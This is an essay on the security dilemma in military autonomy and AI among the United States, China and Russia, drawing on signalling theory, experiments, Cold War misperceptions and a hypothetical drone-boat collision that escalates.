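Drone swarms can create pressure to strike first. Jervis argued that weapons do this when an enemy can destroy them before launch. Thousands of drones packed into one warehouse, or aboard one ship such as China's Sichuan, would be an attractive target, and their owner would be tempted to use them before losing them. Spreading the drones among hundreds of trucks would reduce that pressure but make them easier to hide, and so better suited to surprise attack. Jervis classed weapons that rely on surprise as almost always offensive.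 In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in trucks, moved them deep into Russia and struck bombers parked at air bases. By Jervis's test, the drones' short range would normally have marked them as defensive.

Autonomy adds little to a weapon that a rival could see from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Both might then enter a war expecting to win.

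The test also works only if the rivals agree on whose territory is whose. Taipei and Washington see sea drones that could sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait as defensive. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, so it sees the same drones as a way to keep China out of its own territory.

### How a state could show that it is trustworthy

A state that wants only security cannot prove it by saying so, because an aggressor would say the same thing. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that such a state can prove its intentions with a costly signal, a step that a trustworthy state would risk and an untrustworthy one would not. Here a trustworthy state is one that, like the states in the stag hunt, prefers mutual restraint to arming alone, and an untrustworthy state has the opposite preference.

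In Kydd's model, two states meet twice, and the stakes can differ between the meetings. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states both suffer if they hold back and their rival does not. But an untrustworthy state that holds back also gives up the chance to exploit a rival who is holding back too, so it is less willing to take the first step. It may still take a trivial step to lull its rival before the larger decision. If the step is very dangerous, even a trustworthy state will refuse. Somewhere between these extremes is a step that only trustworthy states will take, and taking it shows the rival that they can be trusted. Kydd used the model to interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's policy at the end of the Cold War, when Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe gave up positions that an expansionist state would have wanted to keep.

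Scholars known as offensive realists reject this, arguing that states can never be confident about each other's intentions and must assume the worst. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, ran a laboratory experiment on this dispute at Purdue University with 321 people, most of them undergraduates. The experimenters gave each player either stag-hunt or prisoner's-dilemma payoffs and told players the odds that their partner was trustworthy. Each pair then played two rounds for money, with first-round stakes ranging from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes.

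Kydd's mechanism worked only weakly. Trustworthy pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been middling. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 percent of cooperative signals came from trustworthy players, so a signal was weak evidence of trustworthiness. That share rose to nearly 85 percent at the highest stakes. But when players began with only a one-in-three chance of a trustworthy partner, trustworthy pairs still ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at middling stakes. In theory, all of these pairs should have cooperated at one or more of those stakes.

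Low trust may be so hard to overcome partly because it narrows the range of first steps that can tell a trustworthy state from an untrustworthy one. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used, and trust at one in three, a first step can do this if its stakes are between two-thirds of the later stakes and twice the later stakes. At one in ten, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent of the later stakes. A government with only a rough idea of its rival's fears could easily miss it. The range can disappear if an untrustworthy state gains enough from deception. In the earlier example, arming alone is worth 3 to a trustworthy state and 5 to an untrustworthy one. A successful deception then earns the untrustworthy state 3 extra points in the second round (5 instead of 2), while cooperation earns a trustworthy state only 2 (4 instead of 2). Once trust falls below 2/7, no first step can tell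 them apart.

Students playing for a dollar are a poor model for governments, which have intelligence services and long histories with their rivals. But the students had an easier task in one respect, because each player saw exactly what the other had done. A general cannot see whether a rival army has switched off the search function in its drones, so switching it off would reassure nobody. A useful signal would have to involve something visible, such as where a state stations its armed boats.

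### Real quarrels

All this assumes that mistrust is the main obstacle. Critics reply that the great powers arm because they want incompatible things. Russia invaded Ukraine and claims to have annexed part of it, and both armies now use drones to fight over that land. China wants to rule Taiwan and has never ruled out force, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons to defend itself. Either side would gain a great deal from being the only one with a weapon that could decide a war over the island, so the contest looks more like the prisoner's dilemma.

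Jervis took seriously the danger of mistaking an aggressor for a peaceful rival. British leaders in the 1930s, he wrote, had learned from the First World War to avoid needless spirals of hostility. They treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, and a policy that might have suited a peaceful Germany helped to destroy Europe. A state that makes this mistake can lose its independence, which is worse than missing a chance for restraint because it wrongly feared a peaceful rival.

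The critics are right about Ukraine and largely right about weapons for a war over Taiwan. But a territorial dispute does not determine the payoffs for every weapon or every use of a weapon. The United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma over sea drones in the Taiwan Strait and a stag hunt over preventing a drone collision that neither government ordered. It therefore makes sense to ask which game applies to each limit.

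A conflict of interest doesn't rule out agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rivals that consider pausing the development of advanced AI, each tempted to continue in secret. Restraint can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement, though mutual racing remains possible even then. In Gan's numerical example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes cooperation impossible from the start. The example is hypothetical and concerns AI development, not weapons, but the same condition would apply to any agreement that a country could break in secret.

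### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in 2021 that the military competition in AI was not an arms race, though writers often call it one. The term usually means that rivals are building weapons unusually fast in response to each other. He said that spending on military AI was a small part of defence budgets, and that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses such as maintenance and logistics, so an army that adopts it is not necessarily adding weapons. He still worried that competition would lead governments to skimp on testing.

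His point about spending has weakened for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon has requested much more money for its autonomous warfare office, although part of the increase may come from moving programmes between offices. His point about general-purpose technology still holds. An agreement to slow down "military AI" would cover repair schedules as well as attack drones, and neither side would know what it had given up.

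The phrase can also influence the competition it describes. Rendall and colleagues, writing about AI that could match or surpass humans at most intellectual tasks, found that Americans had begun to speak of a race with China although China did not yet seem determined to race. They warned that the United States could provoke the race it feared. In the payoff example, a government that constantly hears its rival talk of winning will lower its estimate of p, and that estimate may fall below the threshold even if no new weapon has appeared.

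### Do the programmes respond to one another?

The clearest evidence that rivals respond to each other's weapons comes from the war in Ukraine, where each side's jamming has forced the other to redesign its drones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) cites the war as proof that competition overwhelms restraint, claiming that both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. The working paper is preliminary, and its numbers are hard to reconcile with the governments' own. Vladimir Putin's figure for Russian production in 2024 averages about 125,000 a month. The escalation is real, but it shows little about whether rivals at peace could hold back, because two armies already fighting each other need drones for immediate use, whatever the other side plans to build next year.

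The evidence on the United States and China consists mostly of official statements. Kathleen Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine also cites adversaries' advances. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of intensifying competition among major countries and said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Such statements show how governments justify their programmes, but officials can also cite a rival to get funding they would want anyway.

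The Chinese forces Hicks wanted to offset are mostly not autonomous. If offsetting them was her real aim, a limit on autonomous weapons alone would leave the United States with most of its motive for building them, even if China gave up every one it has.

Dates are a rough check on what officials say. China launched the Sichuan 16 months after Hicks announced Replicator, but a ship of that size takes years to design and build, so China cannot have started it in response to Replicator. The Phalanx gun and the Harpy are decades older than the current rivalry over AI. Militaries wanted the Phalanx because missiles arrive too fast for human gunners, and the Harpy because radars are dangerous to approach. Those reasons would remain if the rivalry ended.

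Domestic interests can also push states to arm. American component makers benefit from the ban on certain Chinese parts, and the jobs at Anduril's factory give Ohio politicians a reason to support the factory. Jervis noted that peaceful states find cooperation especially hard when a military industry makes weapons attractive for their own sake. In the payoff example, these interests raise the value of arming whatever the rival does, so restraint requires more trust. If the increase is large enough, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

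Better evidence would require yearly spending figures. Before 1914, European governments published enough about their budgets for later scholars to see that spending on one side rose sharply after increases on the other. The United States, China and Russia publish no such figures for autonomous weapons, and none of them is publicly known to have cut a programme to see whether a rival would follow.

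## Why does each side see the other as the reckless one?

American, Chinese and Russian officials all describe their own new weapons as a reluctant response to less scrupulous rivals. Some of what they say about each other is true, but each government judges its rivals from partial information, and people tend to fill gaps with assumptions that make a rival look worse. Better information might make a limit acceptable if much of the suspicion is mistaken, but if it is mostly correct, a limit would mainly restrict the governments that complied.

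### The same accusation from three capitals

In December 2015 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in Washington that authoritarian governments do not trust their own people and so "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". A few months later he said that the United States might face a competitor more willing than itself to give machines authority, and would then have to decide how to compete. The Pentagon similarly cited adversaries' advances in its 2026 targeting doctrine as a reason it might need fully autonomous systems.

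Chinese diplomats blame other countries. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented a position paper on military AI to the CCW's review conference in December 2021. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, he said that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, evidently meaning the United States, though he did not name it. Dong Jun, the defence minister, warned of military misuse of AI at the 2026 Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, and called for rules and security talks. Business Standard's report on the speech added that at least seven university laboratories supporting China's armed forces had been trying to get advanced AI chips from Nvidia.

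Chinese officers writing for each other sound more like Work. Liu Guozhi, the general who then ran the military's science and technology commission, warned in 2017 that those who do not disrupt will be disrupted. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, collected many such texts in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She found that Chinese strategists were closely studying the Third Offset, a Pentagon plan to stay ahead of China and Russia with technologies such as autonomy, and worried that it would leave their forces a generation behind. Work, the plan's chief promoter, was preparing for authoritarian states to automate their armies, and his preparations gave Chinese officers a reason to argue for doing so.

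Vladimir Putin made a similar case in March 2018, when he presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He said that Russia had begun this work after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and that nobody had listened to Russia's objections. He accused Western governments of seeking "unilateral advantages" over Russia. Six months earlier, he had told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly.

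Both sides want AI to help them act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. According to NDTV, the Pentagon predicts in its targeting doctrine that AI will "increase the tempo of operations" and shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. A planner on either side can see this speed as efficient in their own forces but reckless in the other side's.

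Navies talked this way before military AI became a concern. Kinzer (2023), in *Too often, military defense comes off as offense*, quoted the Chinese navy's claim that it was only "watching the house and guarding the courtyard". He also cited Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, whose US Seventh Fleet operates near Chinese waters with about 70 warships, and who thought China was taking a little more each time and somebody had to challenge it.

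Using similar language does not make the three governments equally to blame. Russia invaded Ukraine, whatever the West's motives were. The statements are also poor evidence of what governments privately believe, since a diplomat at a conference has reason to sound peaceful. But they show that a government can cite its rival's recklessness to justify building weapons that the rival considers reckless.

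### Chinese doubts about Chinese weapons

American officials who warn about Chinese military AI seldom mention how much Chinese experts worry about it themselves. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on the subject for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the experts thought AI might widen the American lead. They complained of poor data, weak sensors, and communications networks that an enemy could attack. Some doubted that commanders could trust AI systems or predict their behavior in a crisis.

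Some of the worries are about war starting by accident. Gregory Allen, an American analyst who later worked on AI at the Pentagon, met Chinese officials and scholars at several conferences in 2018. He reported in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that one official feared AI would make governments more willing to take military action, because they risk fewer of their own soldiers when they send machines. Others worried that the two sides had no shared understanding of how to respond if one shot down the other's uncrewed aircraft. American officers have the same concerns.

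China's armed forces last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so they have little combat data of their own for training software. Their newspapers have also complained for a decade that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or cope with surprises. Dennis Blasko, a retired American army officer who follows these publications, has argued that foreigners overlook this self-criticism because most of it appears only in Chinese.

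These doubts partly fit Work's prediction, since leaders who distrust their officers might welcome a machine that advises or replaces them. But the Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, and a weapon that picks its own targets is harder to control than an officer whom the party can promote or arrest. Authoritarian rule could therefore push China toward autonomous weapons or away from them.

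An American analyst who knew only the parades and the slogans would expect Chinese commanders to trust these weapons far more than Chinese experts say they should. The articles do not amount to a plea for restraint, however, since a Chinese engineer who writes that the country's sensors lag behind may be asking for a larger sensor budget.

Chinese readers can make the same mistake about the United States. The American doctrine made news for its sentence on "completely autonomous systems", but the Pentagon also wrote in it that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, according to NDTV. The Pentagon did not supply those guidelines, so a suspicious reader in Beijing could dismiss its caution as insincere.

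### Safeguards that a rival cannot see

Each side takes account of the safeguards on its own weapons but sees few of those on its rival's. American officers know how many tests a drone has been through, which lawyer objected and what the crew's orders say. Their Chinese counterparts know only that the drone exists and that a Pentagon directive requires a senior review, which a deputy secretary can waive. American officers have the same problem when they judge Chinese weapons, with even fewer written rules to go on.

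Part of this is sensible caution. President Trump has already ordered a rewrite of that directive, and any rival could conclude that an American rule might be dropped in the crisis where it mattered. Officials err when they forget that the rival has to doubt their assurances too. Robert Jervis collected examples of this error in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, said that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev "does not need to be convinced of our good intentions". If Dulles was right, Khrushchev had no honest reason to fear American bombers, and any Soviet response to them had to be aggressive.

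Kai Quek, a political scientist in Hong Kong, produced a version of this gap in the laboratory. He assigned some players a strong resolve to stand firm and let them pay to signal it. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, those players paid more often, but their opponents did not back down as the payers expected. The payers misjudged how others would read a signal that seemed obvious to them. The games dealt with threats, however, and a government signalling restraint might fare better or worse.

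### Circumstances at home, character abroad

Psychologists have observed that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. A driver who runs a red light on the way to hospital blames the emergency, but assumes that another driver who does the same is reckless. Jervis argued that governments do much the same. They know the pressures behind their own arms programmes, such as a nervous ally or an ageing weapon, but see only the weapons that a rival's programme produces.

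This habit can lead a government to see even a concession as a threat. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles suggested that the men might go to work in industry and said he would rather have them on guard duty than making atomic bombs. The political scientist Ole Holsti, who studied Dulles's public statements, found that he attributed friendly Soviet moves to weakness and hostile ones to Soviet nature. On that reasoning, no Soviet action could count as evidence of good faith. If China decided to delay a drone swarm today, an official in Washington could likewise attribute the decision to faulty software.

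Jervis added that governments see more planning in a rival's behaviour than is there. Americans know that Replicator fell short partly because of ordinary problems with suppliers and software. A Chinese planner who assumes that the Pentagon carries out its plans might suspect that it has built the missing drones in secret. American officials may likewise see the sale of Chinese motors to Russian drone makers as state policy, when some of the sales are made by traders acting for profit.

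Power may also make a government more fearful. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that Russian elites who considered Russia more powerful also saw more threats to it. An experiment in the United States found more fear when American power was rising than when it was falling. In American diplomatic documents from the Cold War, a stronger sense of American power went with a stronger sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. Surveys and documents alone cannot establish that power caused the fear, but the experiment suggests that it did. If the effect is real, a government that arms to feel safe may not feel safer afterwards.

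A hostile reading of a rival may still be right. Some rivals are greedy and not merely insecure, as Glaser (2024) pointed out in *Fear Factor*, and the standard advice is to deter them.

### What openness reveals and secrecy hides

The United States publishes a detailed defence budget, its rules on autonomous weapons, and audits that embarrass its officials. China publishes its total defence spending with little detail, and it publishes no equivalent rules on autonomous weapons. Americans often conclude that their government has shown good faith and that China has something to hide.

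American openness looks less comforting from Beijing. Some of the most worrying evidence about American plans, such as the budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare office, comes from American publications. Beijing also worries about what is not published, because the Pentagon keeps its most advanced projects classified.

Chinese secrecy conceals restraint as well as ambition. If Beijing displayed an autonomous weapon in a parade and later cancelled it because it failed its tests, Americans would still have a record of the parade but would probably never learn of the cancellation. Beijing may still prefer secrecy, because revealing weaknesses shows an enemy where to attack, and a government that is behind can gain some protection by letting others overestimate it.

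### A careful analyst's arithmetic

Even without bias or unusual secrecy, analysts in two rival countries can reasonably give advice that leads both to arm. Suppose an American analyst must judge whether China is secretly preparing a large build-up of autonomous weapons. If she recommends arming and China is not preparing one, the United States wastes money, a harm of 1. If she recommends restraint and China is preparing one, the United States could lose a war, a harm of 10.

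Let p be the probability of a secret build-up. Arming is a mistake only when there is no build-up, so its expected loss is 1 − p. The expected loss from restraint is 10p. The two are equal when 10p = 1 − p, so p = 1/11, or about 9 percent. If p is higher than that, she should recommend arming.

Suppose an American analyst thinks China is probably showing restraint, with a 15 percent chance that it isn't, and still recommends arming. An equally careful analyst in Beijing with the same estimate of the United States recommends arming too. Both may be right that the other side was planning nothing, and neither has made an error of logic.

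How each side reacts depends on how well it understands the other. The Chinese analyst, who starts from a 15 percent chance that the United States is planning a secret build-up, now sees new American orders for drones. Out of 100 such rivals, 15 would be planning a build-up, and all 15 would order drones. If he realises that a restrained but nervous rival would usually order drones too, say 80 percent of the time, he expects 68 of the other 85 to do so. Only 15 of the 83 rivals ordering drones are then dangerous, and his estimate rises only to 18 percent. If he believes that a restrained rival would order them just 20 percent of the time, he expects 17 of the 85 to do so, and his estimate jumps to 47 percent, or 15 out of 32. In the second case he makes Dulles's mistake of assuming that a rival with good intentions would have seen that it had nothing to fear.

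The ratio of ten to one leaves out the harm a false alarm can do beyond the money spent. If American arming provokes China into a build-up that it would not otherwise have made, the harm from a false alarm might be 5 instead of 1. The threshold then rises to 5/(5 + 10), or one-third, and both analysts should advise restraint at 15 percent. The advice therefore depends heavily on whether anyone involved in the decision is responsible for estimating the rival's response.

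Career incentives also favor overstating threats, because officials rarely lose their jobs for warning of a danger that fails to appear, while missing an attack can end a career. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people in Washington's foreign-policy community and surveyed nearly 500 professionals about China. Opinions varied more than critics of a rigid consensus had claimed. But about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure, and many described groupthink or "hawkflation", a tendency to sound tougher on China than one really is. There is no comparable survey of Chinese officials, whose careers depend on a single party.

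### Do ordinary people reason this way?

In a 2024 study, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek used parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test for security-dilemma thinking, asking whether people fail to see how their own country's defensive actions look to the other side. They found evidence of this failure in both publics, and an early summary of the study describes it as especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

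The experiments also tested a popular remedy, asking people to take the other side's perspective. This changed which policies people preferred, often towards escalation. It could backfire when people felt that their country's identity or goals were under threat. For example, an American who tries to imagine the view from Beijing may picture leaders determined to take Taiwan and become more alarmed.

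Later work on perspective-taking as a remedy is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reused survey data from both countries, found that perspective-taking made people less willing to escalate, but little of this effect came from changing how they saw the security dilemma. Abbe (2026) sides with the sceptics in a monograph on training Americans to understand Chinese decisions. She warns that American observers tend to project their own thinking onto China, that Chinese observers tend to assume hostility, and that perspective-taking can make a conflict worse.

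Reminding people of reassuring facts did little good either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about trade, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, and how each side's fears feed the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But a few lines in a questionnaire are a weak treatment, and people might respond differently if a rival withdrew its forces.

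Evidence on autonomous weapons themselves comes mostly from the United States. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 directive, published two survey experiments in 2016 that compared a plain question with versions that gave people a reason to want the weapons. When asked the plain question, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly among people told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that Horowitz said in a lecture that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries already had the technology.

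Charli Carpenter, whose earlier survey had found most Americans opposed to autonomous weapons, pointed out in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that half of Horowitz's respondents remained opposed even when the question presented the weapons as necessary and effective. She also objected that he tested only arguments in favour and never mentioned malfunctions or civilian deaths. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that he was testing whether opposition would survive the arguments politicians were likely to use. He acknowledged that he had used a convenience sample, which does not represent the whole country. Carpenter's plain question better measures what people think before a campaign starts, while Horowitz's questions show how a government could change their views by pointing to a rival.

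In a Brookings poll of 2,000 American internet users in August 2018, 30 percent wanted AI developed for warfare and 39 percent did not. When the question added that adversaries were already developing it, support rose to 45 percent and opposition fell to 25 percent, while the share of undecided people barely changed. But the pollsters asked both questions in the same survey, so some respondents may have guessed the purpose of the second. "AI for warfare" also covers far more than weapons that choose their own targets.

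Public support for using autonomous weapons seems to depend less on who the enemy is than on what weapons it has. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about using autonomous weapons against either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the choice of enemy made no significant difference, and information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

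People who fear AI do not necessarily want to limit its military use. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. In every country, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI. Yet people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some respondents want their own side to have AI because they consider it dangerous.

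These results matter mainly if officials think as the public does, because officials set weapons policy in both Washington and Beijing. Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and ordinary people, and found that scholars exaggerate the difference between the two. Making decisions in committees may do little to correct misjudgments of an adversary. In an experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information.

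### How well have governments judged their rivals?

In July 1955 American observers at an air show near Moscow counted 28 of the Soviet Union's new Bison long-range bombers. The Soviet air force had far fewer and seems to have flown some of them past twice. American intelligence soon projected as many as 800 Soviet long-range bombers by 1960, and Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. American U-2 spy planes, which began flying over Soviet territory in July 1956, found far too few bombers at the airfields to support the projection. The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200.

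Americans then began to fear Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A 1958 American estimate said the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, American intelligence had used photographs from the first spy satellites to reduce its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure was probably four. Khrushchev's secrecy had hidden his weakness so well that the United States built a much larger missile force than his.

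Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, admitted as much in a 1967 speech. He explained that planners in the early 1960s had known the Soviet Union could build a large force but not whether it would, so they had built up American forces in case it did. With better information, he said, the United States would not have needed so many nuclear weapons. He thought the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a response to the American one.

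In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who opposed McNamara's account of an arms race driven by exaggerated fear, showed that official American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers during the 1960s had repeatedly been too low. The forecasters may have been overcorrecting for the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American estimates had been too high.

Soviet leaders also misjudged their rival's intentions. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. KGB officers in London had orders to count lit windows at the defence ministry and watch for blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, said that his colleagues did not believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. When NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983,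 in an exercise called Able Archer, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war, but no NATO government was planning an attack.

The Soviet biological programme shows the opposite danger, that a rival will sign a ban and secretly break it. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet government then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

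In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth and said so publicly from 1980, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to end the American biological weapons programme, looked into the Soviet explanation during the 1980s and found it plausible. In 1992 he led a team to Sverdlovsk, where they mapped where the victims had been and showed that those places were downwind of the plant. Even the suspicious officials had not grasped the size of the Soviet programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

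Soviet scientists had suspected the Americans just as strongly. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, said that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick and that the United States was still making them. He visited American sites in December 1991, found no sign of a weapons programme, and emigrated to the United States the following year. The United States had in fact stopped, but this did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop.

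Governments also learn the wrong lesson from their last surprise. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come much closer to a nuclear weapon than Western agencies had thought. In 2002, American intelligence declared with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and treated the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. The forces that later invaded Iraq found no stockpiles. But suspicion of Russia was justified in the winter of 2021–22, when American and British intelligence warned that it would invade Ukraine. French and German officials doubted the warning, partly because they thought an invasion would be foolish.

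Aerial and satellite photographs ended fears of bomber and missile gaps because bombers and launchers are large enough to see from above. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, stayed hidden for more than fifteen years because its buildings looked like pharmaceutical plants, and it took a defector to reveal what happened inside. Autonomous weapons are more like Biopreparat, since photographs can't show their software and the civilian factories that make their parts wouldn't look suspicious. An exaggerated fear of a rival's drones could therefore last much longer than the fear of a missile gap did, and so could a successful deception about them.

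## Would mutual limits make the great powers safer?

A government that judged its rival correctly would still have to weigh what it would give up under a limit, and that depends on what the limit covers. Generals have good reasons to want software that keeps a weapon working when its radio link fails, but much weaker reasons to want software that fires at a rival's ship in peacetime before anyone has checked what happened.

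### What armies would give up

Jamming has already pushed Russia and Ukraine towards autonomy, and it would matter at least as much in a war over Taiwan. American forces would be fighting thousands of kilometres from home and relying on satellite and radio links that China would try to cut in the first hours. Without those links, an army could immediately lose the use of any drones that need a remote pilot, while drones that search for targets on their own would keep fighting.

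Autonomy also reduces the need for soldiers. If every drone needs its own pilot, flying a thousand at once takes a thousand pilots and a thousand video links. That is a serious problem for Taiwan, which has 23 million people to China's 1.4 billion and lengthened conscription from four months to a year in 2024. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, lists lower costs and less danger to personnel among the benefits of uncrewed craft, but warns that most militaries have little experience with them and should expect accidents and miscalculation.

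Some attacks come too fast for people to respond to. Suppose 60 missiles and drones reach a ship within two minutes. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only 12 in that time. Navies bought guns like the Phalanx for this reason, but this justifies only an exemption from limits on autonomous weapons for shooting down incoming missiles.

The most ambitious claim for autonomous weapons is that they could prevent a war. A Chinese fleet invading Taiwan would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of open water. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to gain a month for the rest of his forces to arrive. Chinese leaders might not send the fleet if they expected to lose it.

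Studies of such a war give less reason for confidence. Players in the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), a wargame about long-range submarine drones, found them promising for surveillance before a conflict, dealing with mines and swarm attacks in chokepoints. The drones were vulnerable in the shallow, narrow waters of the strait itself, and the organisers judged them useful but not decisive, even in large numbers. Harvard's Belfer Center estimated that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from operational maturity. It also thought Washington unlikely to use them against a blockade, which it considers China's most likely strategy, because officials would worry about escalation and about AI models that nobody can fully explain.

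China could use the same technology to hunt Taiwan's missile launchers and protect a landing. A limit on autonomy alone might hurt the defenders, because they have fewer people. But a limit on numbers might help them, since China makes most of the components and could probably outproduce everyone else.

A state that kept to a limit while its rival cheated would lack the weapons, soldiers who had practised with them and engineers who had found their faults. The rival could load software that searches for targets into thousands of drones overnight. Governments could reduce this danger by allowing research and testing under the limit, since a state that can catch up quickly needs less trust to hold back. But the same research would help a cheat deploy the weapons sooner, so allowing it helps only if the other side would notice in time to respond.

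Some limits do not reward cheating. Experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, considered safety rules for keeping uncrewed craft from colliding. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused them or agreed and then broke them. Avoiding collisions makes a navy safer whatever its rival does, but giving up its best weapon against an invasion fleet makes it safer only if its rival gives up something too.

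### From a collision to a decision by leaders

The case for limits rests largely on how a small accident could escalate. In a hypothetical case, uncrewed American and Chinese patrol boats meet at night in the South China Sea. Collision rules at sea assume that someone is keeping watch, and a CNAS researcher quoted by Breaking Defense considers the existing rules inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable for uncrewed craft. Each boat's software predicts that the other boat will turn away, but neither does, and they collide.

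The crash breaks the Chinese boat's antenna. Its operators ashore see an American vessel come close, and then their screen goes dark, just as it would in an attack. Two armed Chinese boats nearby are programmed to defend the group. Their software detects an impact and a lost signal and classifies the American boat as hostile. Within seconds of the crash, it launches a missile at the American boat, without anyone in either country having made a decision since the boats left port.

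The missile veers towards an American destroyer, whose crew has switched its defences to automatic because of recent tension. The defences shoot down the missile and, still on automatic, fire at the boats that launched it. One shot hits a Chinese support vessel and kills six technicians.

People now take over, but each knows only part of what happened. The American captain knows that his ship was responding to a missile, while the Chinese commander knows that an American boat rammed one of his and that six of his people are dead. Both order their remaining drones to scatter so that one strike cannot destroy them all. To each side, the other's scattering drones look much like drones moving into position to attack.

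The leaders in Washington and Beijing hear of the collision perhaps twenty minutes later. They can wait, telephone each other, or strike first. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under such pressure may receive options generated by software, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. A president who hears that the software estimates an 85 percent chance of attack has no quick way to find out how it arrived at that figure.

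The collision did little harm, but the automatic fire at vessels was dangerous. If a person had been required to approve any shot at a rival's vessel, the episode would have ended as a dispute over a broken antenna. A fleet that waits for approval may lose ships in a real surprise attack, but the destroyer could keep its automatic defence against the missile and require approval only before firing at the launcher.

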